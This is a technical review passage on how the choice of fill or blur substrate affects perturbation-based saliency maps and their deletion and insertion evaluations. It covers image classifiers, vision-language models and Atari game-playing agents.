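The assumption in the second step can also fail. Removing pixels with strongly negative values, which counted as evidence against the class, initially raised scores in Brocki and Chung's follow-up, *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023). Losing such evidence could offset some of the artifacts' effect and make $U$ too small. This probably affected the 2022 experiment less, because it ranked pixels without regard to sign, so the least important ones had values near zero.

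### Why a wider blur is only a partial remedy

Increasing $\sigma$ reduces the residual information in any given pattern, but large objects require very wide filters. For the 64-pixel square to contribute only 10% of its own blurred colour, $\sigma$ must be about 76 pixels, a third of the width of a 224-pixel image. With such a wide filter, the result also depends on how the software fills in pixels beyond the edge of the image.

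As $\sigma$ grows, the blurred copy approaches a single colour. Brocki and Chung describe a trade-off in which a slight blur introduces almost no artifacts but barely removes any information, while a very wide one resembles a constant fill. For a patch of stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, a $\sigma$ of 3 leaves 84% of the contrast and a $\sigma$ of 14 leaves 2%. At 2%, the network receives a nearly flat patch in the middle of a striped surface, and no choice of $\sigma$ can remove the stripes without flattening the patch.

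A wide blur therefore has the same weaknesses as a constant fill. The patch can have a visible outline and resemble an object, and content that already matches the average colour gets a saliency value near zero. A softer colour alone probably won't prevent missingness bias, since mean-colour fill didn't in Jain and colleagues' 2022 tests. But until $\sigma$ becomes very large, the blur's colour follows the neighbourhood, so the patch usually contrasts less with its surroundings than a black square would.

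Training the model on altered images can reduce artifacts, but it suits zero fill better than blur. In their follow-up, Brocki and Chung set random pixels and small squares to zero in half of the training batches. The resulting models were more robust to missing pixels but slightly less accurate, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 76.2% to 74.7%. Brocki and Chung suggest that the same approach would work with other fills, including blur. Training on blurred regions would reduce artifacts, but the model would probably also learn to use more of the information left in those regions, so important regions might get even lower scores. Zero fill doesn't have this problem because it leaves no information inside the region.

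### Blurred images and recent models

Research from 2026 suggests that newer models often tolerate mild blur well. Wolff and colleagues measured OpenCLIP ViT-H-14's accuracy on pictures from 16 broad categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Most of the pictures already had some other distortion. A blur with a $\sigma$ of 2.5 lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72. People who saw the unblurred pictures for a fifth of a second also averaged 0.72. A rough outline is often enough to tell so few categories apart, so the model would probably lose more accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

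*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model that answers questions about images, kept its accuracy of 97% under a blur with a $\sigma$ of 2, while a compressed version lost 3 points. The test used only about 100 images on which another model had already answered correctly, so it may have favoured simple ones.

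Much stronger blur does impair these models. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested two Qwen models and one LLaVA model on twelve sets of questions about images. They blurred each image in seven steps, up to a filter 61 pixels across ($\sigma$ = 9.5 by the default rule in common image libraries). At the last step, they say, object outlines were completely indistinguishable. Average accuracy fell by 23 and 28 percentage points for the Qwen models and by 12 for LLaVA. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above chance for yes-or-no questions.

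Yet 32% and 29% of the two Qwen models' answers, and 48% of LLaVA's, didn't change at any of the seven steps. On RePOPE, 93.3% of these unchanged answers were correct. The models could be using information that survived the blur, but they could also be answering from general knowledge. In one example, a Qwen model said that cows were eating hay and kept this answer as the blur increased, although the correct answer was grain.

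A drop of zero under blur is correct if the model answers from general knowledge, because the image is then unimportant to the answer, but it is an error if the model uses a blurred outline. Repeating the test without the image, or with a constant fill, helps to separate the two cases. If the answer stays the same under blur but changes when the image is removed, it probably depended on information the blur left behind.

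Heavy blurs in recent work are hard to compare with older ones because image sizes differ. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses a blur radius of 30 and still describes the global structure of the image as preserved. If the radius means $\sigma$ and an image is 1,000 pixels wide, this is equivalent to a $\sigma$ of only 6.7 on a 224-pixel image. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise uses blur to suppress small text and texture while largely keeping the layout of the scene. Both papers keep the coarse structure so that they can test whether a model uses fine detail, whereas blur used to remove a region for a saliency map has to remove the coarse structure as well.

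## Blurred frames in the study of Atari agents

Researchers also often use blur to study agents that play video games, whose frames consist mostly of flat colours and small, sharp objects. Blur leaves the flat colours almost unchanged and spreads a small object around its old position. Blur-based maps have done badly in several tests on such agents, but some of these results come from the formula that turns changes in the agent's output into a score.

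A game-playing agent receives a frame at each time step and returns a preference for each possible action, such as moving left or firing. Many agents also return a value estimate, which predicts how much reward they will collect from that point on. A saliency map can explain either output.

### Greydanus and colleagues' method (2018)

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents on Atari games and shrank each frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels. To test a point $p$ in the current frame $I_t$, they blend in a blurred copy $A$ of the same frame, made with a $\sigma$ of 3 pixels:

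$$I'_t = m \odot I_t + (1-m)\odot A, \qquad m(u) = 1 - e^{-\lVert u-p\rVert^2/50}$$

The mask $m$ is 0 at the tested point and rises towards 1 with distance from it. The paper defines the mask the other way round, as a Gaussian spot with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). The blurred copy makes up 61% of the mixture 5 pixels from the tested point and 14% at 10 pixels.

The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the output, with one map for the action preferences $\pi$ and another for the value estimate $V$:

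$$S_\pi(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I_t) - \pi(I'_t)\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I_t) - V(I'_t)\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ denotes the logits, the raw preferences that the softmax function converts to probabilities. Testing only every fifth pixel in each direction reduces the number of altered frames from 6,400 to 256.

Greydanus and colleagues chose blur to avoid the artifacts of a constant fill, and describe it as adding "spatial uncertainty". If the tested point is on the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels, and the agent becomes less certain where the ball is. Making the ball's location less certain is a more modest aim than removing the ball, although they also describe the score as the effect of removing information.

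The researchers checked the method on agents whose strategy they already knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent played alike, but their saliency maps were clearly different in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust one before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

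This is good evidence that the method can find a small feature with strong contrast. However, hint pixels are close to an ideal case for blur, because their brightness encodes the information and even a narrow filter mixes neighbouring hints together.

### What blur does to a ball and a wall

Suppose a white ball covers 2 by 2 pixels on a black background, and the blurred spot is centred on it. The blur reduces the ball's peak brightness to about 7% of its original value, but about three quarters of its total brightness remains in the frame, spread evenly around the same centre. Each unit in the last convolutional layer of Greydanus and colleagues' network draws on an area of 31 by 31 pixels, so the network could in principle add up this faint brightness and recover the ball's position.

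The spacing of the test points leaves more of the ball intact. If the ball lies midway between four of them, every nearby spot is centred slightly away from it, and the ball keeps more than a quarter of its contrast. Most of the remaining contrast is sharp because it comes from the unblurred frame.

Blurring barely changes flat areas, as in photographs. At this blur width, even a block 20 pixels wide, a quarter of the frame's width, keeps almost all of its colour in the middle. Blurring also leaves empty space unchanged, so the map gives the area above an agent's ship a value of zero even if the agent fires only when that area is clear.

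Information left in the blurred frame might help explain one of Greydanus and colleagues' findings about Pong. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent didn't need to see the ball in each frame because the game is deterministic, and that it had learned a precise series of moves against this particular opponent. But the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent keeps its memory of earlier frames, and the smear still shows where the ball is. The agent may have relied on the ball more than the map suggests. The blur must have been strong enough in some cases, though, because the map centred on the ball once the agent had hit its winning shot.

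Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that blurring and other pixel edits create out-of-distribution frames, which the game could never generate. They prefer to change the game's state so that it renders a valid frame.

They used this approach to test a popular interpretation of Breakout maps, in which high saliency at a gap in the brick wall means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the bricks, the saliency pattern did not move with the gap, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle. Blurring the original gap changed the output, but the agent evidently hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels.

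Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. One claim was that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour. A local blur would test this poorly because it would hardly change a uniform background.

### SARFA and the choice of score

The squared change in all the logits can be large even when the agent's choice doesn't change. For example, adding the same nonzero number to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged but gives a positive saliency score.

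Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a different score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It uses Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action, and asks whether a region matters for the action the agent chose. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, and let $\Delta p$ be the drop in the chosen action's probability after the perturbation.
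2. Leave out the chosen action and measure how much the probabilities of the others shift relative to each other. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if they don't shift. Convert it to a similarity, $K = 1/(1+D)$.
3. Combine the two with the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and chooses the first. If hiding a region lowers all three by 1, Greydanus and colleagues' formula, applied to the Q-values, gives 1.5, while SARFA gives 0. If hiding another region lowers only the chosen action's value, also by 1, their formula gives 0.5 and SARFA gives 0.39. The two scores rank the regions in opposite orders. The first region affects how good the agent's situation is, and the second affects which action it prefers.

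Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who each tried fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 41% with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' score. Blur can't explain this gap, because the perturbation in chess removes a piece from the board. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues used Greydanus and colleagues' code and agents, and SARFA's maps still looked more focused, so a map can change considerably while the substrate stays the same.

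### Huber and colleagues' benchmark (2021)

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods: occlusion with black squares, Greydanus and colleagues' blur, RISE, LIME and SARFA. They call the blur method "Noise Sensitivity", although it doesn't use random noise. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which output one Q-value per action. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

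Huber and colleagues first tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps for 1,000 frames of each game. A faithful map should change considerably. Most maps did, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the agent's decision.

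Two follow-up runs showed that the blur wasn't causing the maps' weak dependence on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Keeping it but scoring only the chosen action, as the occlusion method does, made the maps depend much more strongly on that layer. Huber and colleagues suggest that the original scoring formula picks up a general disturbance across all the outputs.

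The second test measured whether the pixels that a map ranks highest influence the agent. It started with a fully hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, from most to least important. If the map is good, the output for the agent's original action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

Huber and colleagues ran this insertion test with a black fill and with random colours. They also measured two quantities: the Q-value, divided by its value for the intact frame, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the general value of the situation. These are the averages with the black fill:

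| Game | Measure | Black squares | Blur | RISE | SARFA | Best LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 1.97 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
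| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Blur beat the random map every time, but often narrowly, and on the Q-value it came last among the five methods in three of the four games. SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. It was weaker on the Q-value, which fits its design. For example, none of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at marked the game's displayed score, while the other methods' maps regularly did.

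The black squares no longer led when the fill was random colours. In Pac-Man, their Q-value score fell to 0.54, below the random map's 0.85, while blur scored 0.75 and RISE 1.10. For the advantage, the random map beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

### How much of the result comes from the substrate

The main comparison can't isolate the effect of blur, because the methods also differ in their scores and in the size and shape of the hidden regions. SARFA didn't use blur in this comparison either. Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on ten frames, and black circles with a radius of 2 pixels worked best for SARFA among the settings that met their time limit.

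Huber and colleagues accepted only settings that produced a map within three seconds, which also put blur at a disadvantage. In tuning, Greydanus and colleagues' method did much better with a radius of 2 pixels than with 3, scoring 3.08 against 0.94 on a combined measure. But the smaller radius took 5.8 seconds per map, so the benchmark used the larger one. Black squares 2 pixels wide took only 2.8 seconds.

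Two additional runs changed only the substrate. One replaced the black squares with grey ones, and the other replaced SARFA's black circles with blurred ones. The table gives the Q-value results for the squares and the advantage results for SARFA:

| Game | Fill in the test | Black squares | Grey squares | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
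| Pac-Man | Random | 0.54 | 2.98 | −0.74 | 1.12 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | Random | −0.72 | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.40 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Frostbite | Random | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Space Invaders | Random | −0.70 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

For SARFA, maps made with blur did worse than maps made with black in all four games when the test used a black fill, and better in all four when it used random colours. The choice between blur and black clearly matters, but these results mostly show that a black-fill test favours maps made with a black fill, not that either is better overall.

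Huber and colleagues were surprised that blur's results depended so much on the test, since one reason for using blur is to avoid choosing a colour. The games' black backgrounds may partly explain this. A black patch never changes a black pixel, so a map made with it tends to rank the background low. This does no harm in a test that starts from a black frame, because the background is already correct. In a test that starts from random colours, some of the background may have to be uncovered before the agent can recognise an object. Grey patches change black pixels, and blur changes those near bright objects, so both give some weight to an object's immediate surroundings.

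The score matters too. SARFA with blur had a higher advantage result than Greydanus and colleagues' method, which also used blur, in all eight combinations of game and test fill. However, the radius also differed (2 pixels against 3), and the gap was negligible in Breakout with the black fill (0.21 against 0.19). Together with the result for randomised weights, these results still suggest that a good part of the Greydanus method's weak performance comes from its original formula.

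Huber and colleagues did not run the insertion test on Greydanus and colleagues' method with black in place of blur, which would have been the most direct comparison. The benchmark also does not measure how much of an object remains usable after blurring. It supports the claim that rankings depend on the test's fill more strongly than the claim that residual information misleads people who study game agents.

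### When the blurred spot looks like the target

Blur can also add evidence. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach for a ball-shaped target using a 64 by 64 pixel camera image. They trained some of the agents with domain randomisation, which changes the colours and textures of everything except the target at every time step. This is meant to make agents robust enough to work outside the simulator.

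When Dai and colleagues applied the blur from Greydanus and colleagues, certain agents sometimes mistook the blurred spot for the target. Blurring an irrelevant part of the scene could then change the agent's output and give that part a high saliency value. Dai and colleagues consider this a failing of the saliency method, not necessarily of the agent. They don't report how often it happened or whether it affected only agents trained with domain randomisation.

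They don't explain the confusion either, but the shape of the spot may have contributed. Blurring a textured surface produces a smooth, round patch, and the target was also smooth and round. On a plain surface, the blur would have changed very little. Blurring can therefore leave too much of the original content in one part of a scene and add a false object in another.

Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with content from an average frame. They averaged frames from many test episodes pixel by pixel, then filled a circle of radius 5 pixels with the corresponding part of the average. The fill roughly represents what usually appears at that position. Judging by eye, they found fewer artifacts in their example maps than in those made with blur.

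This works well for the target, which appears in a different place in each episode and so almost disappears from the average. It works poorly for content that rarely changes, such as the base of the robot, because the average contains an exact copy of it. The method also requires a fixed camera, since otherwise the same pixel would show different parts of the scene.

### Use of the method in 2025

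Researchers still use Greydanus and colleagues' blur. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method and lists three later works that build on it. Beylier and colleagues used it in November 2025, alongside two gradient-based checks. They kept the Gaussian spot but measured the change in the network's last hidden layer instead of its output, so the output layer has no influence on their maps. Huber and colleagues had earlier found the original score insensitive to that layer.

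In a custom version of Pong, the blur maps and the two gradient-based checks placed more than 60% of the total saliency on the background. The study's main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, placed more of it on the balls, paddles and displayed scores. Some of the background saliency in the blur maps is probably due to the size of the blurred spot. A spot centred 5 pixels from a ball still replaces 61% of the ball with its blurred version, so the empty pixels around a ball receive part of its saliency.

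The broad patterns were the same across all four methods. In Breakout, for example, each method showed that two kinds of Q-learning agent relied heavily on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues confirmed this by changing the bricks' colour. These agents then scored almost nothing, while two other kinds of agent that relied less on the bricks played about as well as before. Blur detected the bricks even though it preserves the colour of large flat areas, perhaps because it disturbed the wall's edges and gaps.

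## What happens to maps and scores when only the substrate changes

Changing only the substrate can move the highlight in a saliency map from one part of an object to another, and it can reverse which of two maps scores better in a test. Huber and colleagues found such reversals in additional runs on Atari agents. Experiments on photographs show that both effects can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often the substrate matters.

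### RISE maps with five substrates

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), Brunke, Agrawal and George ran RISE on ResNet-50 with five substrates: black, mid-grey (127 on the 0-to-255 scale), white, the mean colour (as in the original RISE), and a copy of the photograph blurred with a $\sigma$ of 10 pixels. Each map explained the class to which the network gave the highest probability.

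Brunke, Agrawal and George used only photographs that passed their convergence check, to rule out chance differences between sets of random masks. At the standard settings, 389 of 1,000 photographs had passed. To save computing time, they compared substrates using 16,384 masks per map, half as many as in that earlier test.

Some of the maps still changed a great deal. In one photograph, RISE highlighted more people with one substrate than with another. In a photograph of a bird, it highlighted the left wing with one substrate and the feet with another. Someone using the map to find which part of the bird the network relies on would reach a different conclusion with each substrate.

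A bird with dark wings and pale feet could produce these changes, because black fill alters the feet more and white fill alters the wings more. The paper doesn't trace the changes to particular colours.

Brunke, Agrawal and George show four photographs, which they picked because the maps differed, but don't count how often this happens. Their convergence check may also have excluded certain kinds of image, so the comparison may underrepresent photographs with several objects of the same class. They suggest that RISE performed poorly on a photograph of several goldfish because at least one fish was visible under almost every mask, so the score was nearly always high. With five separate fish, each visible half of the time, 97% of masks leave at least one visible. If each fish is visible a tenth of the time, the figure falls to 41%, and the score varies enough to show which regions matter.

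### How deletion and insertion score a map

Maps from different saliency methods often disagree even on the same substrate. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network. Researchers therefore need to test which map better reflects what the network uses, and the most popular tests are deletion and insertion.

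The deletion test replaces pixels from most to least salient, usually with zeros, until the fill covers the whole image. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels replaced, and a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from the fill, usually a blurred copy of the image, and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

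Suppose the probability is 0.9 for an intact photograph. Deleting successive quarters of the image in the order one map ranks them lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of about 0.23. Deleting quarters in another map's order lowers the probability to 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, for a score of 0.60. Lower deletion scores are better, so the first map ranks above the second.

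The usual choice of fills goes back to Petsiuk and colleagues, who used blur for insertion to avoid artifacts and a constant for deletion to avoid residual information. The two scores therefore depend on different fills. If one map scores better on deletion and another on insertion, the cause could be the order of the pixels or the change of fill.

Neither fill is neutral. Nieradzik and colleagues show an insertion curve that starts near 0 for a black image, fluctuates, and ends at a probability of about 0.65 for the complete photograph. They attribute such fluctuations to images that differ from the training data, and note that a network might mistake the zeroed pixels for an additional object. The area under the curve includes these fluctuations as well as the effect of the missing content.

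With the same fill, deletion and insertion are equivalent to the two removal orders in Samek and colleagues' test. Deletion uses the order "most relevant first" (MoRF). Insertion is "least relevant first" (LeRF) in reverse, because removing the least important 75% of an image gives the same result as restoring the most important 25% to a fully filled image. MoRF scores usually measure the area over the curve instead of under it, so a higher MoRF score is better.

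### The fill can reverse the winner

Brunke, Agrawal and George also used these two orders to compare RISE with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations and gradients at a late network layer. They replaced one pixel at a time until they had replaced the whole image.

With the mean-colour fill, Grad-CAM had a better MoRF score than RISE on a photograph of a chimpanzee but a worse one on a photograph of a beacon. A result on one image is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same fill.

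In one test on a photograph of a flamingo, the RISE and Grad-CAM maps stayed fixed and only the fill changed. When the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), RISE scored better with the blurred fill and Grad-CAM scored better with the mean colour. Removal order also changed the result with the blurred fill, where Grad-CAM scored better if the least relevant pixels were removed first (LeRF). The other LeRF experiments reportedly led to the same conclusions as MoRF.

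Averaging over many images should reduce the influence of odd cases, but it also gives images unequal weight. If an image starts at a probability of 0.4, its score can fall by at most 0.4, while one that starts at 0.9 can contribute more than twice as much. Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove this imbalance but magnify small fluctuations in images with a low starting probability.

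They conclude that current perturbation methods are unreliable and shouldn't be used in practice. A handful of photographs and one network are too little evidence for that. But the flamingo example does show that a ranking obtained with one fill may not hold with another, which makes benchmarks with a single fill questionable.

### Eleven substrates and more than fifteen methods

A larger comparison found the same problem in deletion rankings. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper is dated June 2024, although it appeared online only in December 2025. They used eleven fills:

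- **Constants:** zero, a random colour, the mean colour of the dataset, its median colour, and the mean colour of the image itself.
- **Noise:** values from a uniform distribution or a normal distribution.
- **Shuffled pixels:** pixels from anywhere in the image, or only from the surrounding area.
- **Altered frequencies:** versions of the image that randomise either the strengths of the waves that make it up or their positions.

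The ranking of saliency methods under deletion changed markedly with the fill, so someone could make a particular method look good by choosing a fill that favours it. Insertion gave more stable rankings across 14,000 maps.

Gaussian blur was not among the eleven fills, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would rank under blur. The closest fill is probably local shuffling, which also destroys fine detail while keeping the average colour of each neighbourhood. However, shuffling creates speckle, which blur removes.

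Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion is misleading. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, so with a good map, most of the area under the curve accumulates before much of the image has been removed. Insertion starts with pure fill, and the probability can rise while the image is still an unnatural patchwork.

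According to their explanation, a map scores well on the insertion test if its top pixels quickly make the image look familiar to the network again. This may depend little on the starting fill, which would keep the ranking stable. A stable ranking could then reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images more than how well the maps identify important pixels. The explanation fits their measurements, but it doesn't rule out that some methods really are better with every fill.

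The 80% figure also doesn't apply directly to the usual insertion test, because that test starts from a blurred photograph. A blurred photograph is probably closer than noise to the images a network was trained on, since natural photographs contain out-of-focus areas. That may make the usual test more reliable in this respect, but the blurred photograph already contains some of the information that the test is supposed to add.

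Stability also depended on the network. Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment on a vision transformer with nine fills and 6,000 maps. Deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion depended on the fill more than it had with ResNet-50.

### Removing information and staying close to the training data

Picard and colleagues rated each fill by two measurements, taken as the fill gradually replaced the image. One measures how much information the fill removes. Content that the network recognises tends to strengthen its logits, so they took a larger drop in the logits to mean that the fill had removed more information.

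The other one measures how far the altered image is from the training data. It takes the distance between the image's internal activations in the network and those of the nearest training image. A large distance means that the image is unlike any the network was trained on. Activations suit this purpose better than pixels because an image can look odd to a person yet produce typical activations, or the reverse.

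The existing fills that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data, and none did well on both measurements. Brocki and Chung had described a similar trade-off for blur widths. Picard and colleagues designed a fill for each network that improved on this trade-off. They reject fills from generative models because these can restore the evidence the test should remove.

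The study's measure of removal doesn't separate residual information from artifacts. An image of only zero fill contains nothing from the original photograph, but the network still produces logits for it. In the study, ResNet-50 confidently assigned many images made entirely of fill to a class. Suppose a constant fill removes a dog completely, but the network responds to the fill as it would to a curtain. The logits could stay strong because of that response, giving the fill a poor removal score.

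A low logit is therefore encouraging, because it suggests that neither the original content nor the fill is producing much evidence. A high logit could come from either, and applying the same fill to images of unrelated objects helps distinguish the two. If the model predicts the same class for all of them, the evidence comes from the fill. If its predictions still depend on the original object, some information has survived.

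### Why even a linear model has no single best map

To show that the problem isn't limited to deep networks, Picard and colleagues analysed a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. For two pixels with values $x = (0.9, 0.6)$ and weights $w = (1, 1.3)$, the output is $0.9 + 0.78 = 1.68$.

With zero fill, deleting pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.9, and deleting pixel 2 lowers it by 0.78. The outputs after each deletion add up to 0.78 + 0 = 0.78 if pixel 1 is deleted first, and 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 if pixel 2 is deleted first. A lower total is better, so the best map ranks pixel 1 first.

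Gradient times input, which multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, gives this ranking. So do occlusion with zero fill, RISE, and integrated gradients with a zero reference. The plain gradient is just the weights, 1 and 1.3, so it ranks pixel 2 first. Picard and colleagues' first proposition, that methods ranking by $wx$ are optimal for deletion with zero fill, is correct.

Their second proposition covers a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the original pixels. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the output by 0.5 on average when added to pixel 1 and by 0.65 when added to pixel 2. Pixel 2 has the larger effect, so it ranks first, as in the plain gradient. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which are identical in a linear model, get the best deletion score under this noise.

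This conclusion has the wrong sign. Positive noise on a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, and a lower output scores better on the deletion test. Adding noise to pixel 1 first gives average outputs of 2.18 and 2.83, a total of 5.01, while starting with pixel 2 gives 2.33 and 2.83, a total of 5.16. Starting with pixel 1 is therefore better, and the plain gradient gives the worst possible order.

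The error is in the last step of the proof. The proof minimises a sum in which the pixel altered first has the largest coefficient. This sum is smallest when the largest coefficient is paired with the smallest weight, but the proof pairs it with the largest weight. The proof for zero fill contains a sum of the same form but omits a minus sign. Its conclusion is still right, because deletion with zeros subtracts $wx$ from the output.

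Subtracting the noise instead of adding it would make the second proposition true. Ranking pixels by the absolute size of the change would also put pixel 2 first in the example. Noise with a mean of 0 wouldn't help, because every order would then give the same average output.

The noise in the proposition also differs from that in the experiments, where uniform noise replaces the pixels, according to Picard and colleagues' list of fills. Replacing a pixel this way lowers the output by $w(x - 0.5)$ on average, which is 0.40 for pixel 1 and 0.13 for pixel 2, so pixel 1 still ranks first.

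Their broader claim survives these problems. If the second weight is 2 instead of 1.3, zero fill and replacement noise disagree about the best order:

| Weights | Treatment of the pixel | Average drop, pixel 1 | Average drop, pixel 2 | Best deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.3 | Zero fill | 0.90 | 0.78 | Pixel 1 first |
| 1 and 1.3 | Added noise | −0.50 | −0.65 | Pixel 1 first |
| 1 and 1.3 | Replacement by noise | 0.40 | 0.13 | Pixel 1 first |
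| 1 and 2 | Zero fill | 0.90 | 1.20 | Pixel 2 first |
| 1 and 2 | Replacement by noise | 0.40 | 0.20 | Pixel 1 first |

For a linear model and any fill $a$, ranking the pixels by $w(x-a)$ gives the best order for both deletion and insertion. In theory, then, insertion should be as sensitive to the fill as deletion, so Picard and colleagues looked for another explanation of insertion's stability in ResNet-50.

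### Scoring a map with the substrate that produced it

The linear case also explains why a map has an advantage when the test uses the substrate that produced it. Occlusion with a fill $a$ gives each pixel the value $w(x-a)$. Ranking pixels by this value gives the best possible deletion score with the same fill, so even a map that better reflects what a user means by importance cannot beat it on that test.

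This guarantee doesn't hold when the test uses a different fill from the map. In the example with weights 1 and 2, an occlusion map made with zeros ranks pixel 2 first. It scores better than a map made with mid-grey when the test also uses zeros, but worse when the test replaces pixels with uniform noise.

The advantage is harder to notice because the map and the test are insensitive to the same content. A blur-based map ranks a clear sky last, and the sky's position in the ranking makes almost no difference in a blur-based test. The same is true of grey content under a grey fill.

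In a deep network, a map tends to score better when the test uses the same substrate as the map, but this isn't guaranteed, because the effect of hiding one region depends on which others are already hidden. Huber and colleagues' Atari results fit this tendency well, since SARFA's black-based maps beat its blur-based ones only when the test also used black.

The flamingo photograph is a counterexample. Brunke, Agrawal and George made the RISE map with the mean colour, yet it beat Grad-CAM when the test used a blurred fill and lost when the test used the mean colour. They also point out that the RISE map's own MoRF score was higher with blur. That is weaker evidence, because changing the fill changes every map's score, and a higher score for one map doesn't show that the fill favours it over others. The change of winner is more relevant, but it concerns a single photograph.

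RISE also differs from the linear case in ways that could weaken the advantage. Its soft masks hide about half of the image at a time, while the deletion test removes individual pixels completely, in one particular order. The two procedures can therefore give the network very different images even when they use the same fill colour.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed combining the two removal orders to make rankings less dependent on the fill. Their measure, the Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), is the area under the curve when the least important pixels go first minus the area when the most important go first:

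$$\text{SRG} = \text{insertion score} - \text{deletion score}$$

A higher SRG is better. Samek and colleagues' 2015 measure, the area between the perturbation curves, is essentially the same difference, but they used it to compare fills.

Subtraction should help if the fill disturbs the scores equally in both orders. For example, a map with an insertion score of 0.6 and a deletion score of 0.2 has an SRG of 0.4. If a harsher fill lowers both scores by 0.1, the SRG is still 0.4. But if the fill forms a misleading pattern only when it covers the most important pixels, it affects one curve more than the other, and subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect.

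Other researchers adopted SRG for this reason. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) uses it to evaluate explanations of three ImageNet networks, and describes it as more reliable than either order alone. The evaluation replaces pixels with the image's mean pixel value, in ten steps. Because it uses only one fill, its conclusions depend on SRG being robust to the choice of fill.

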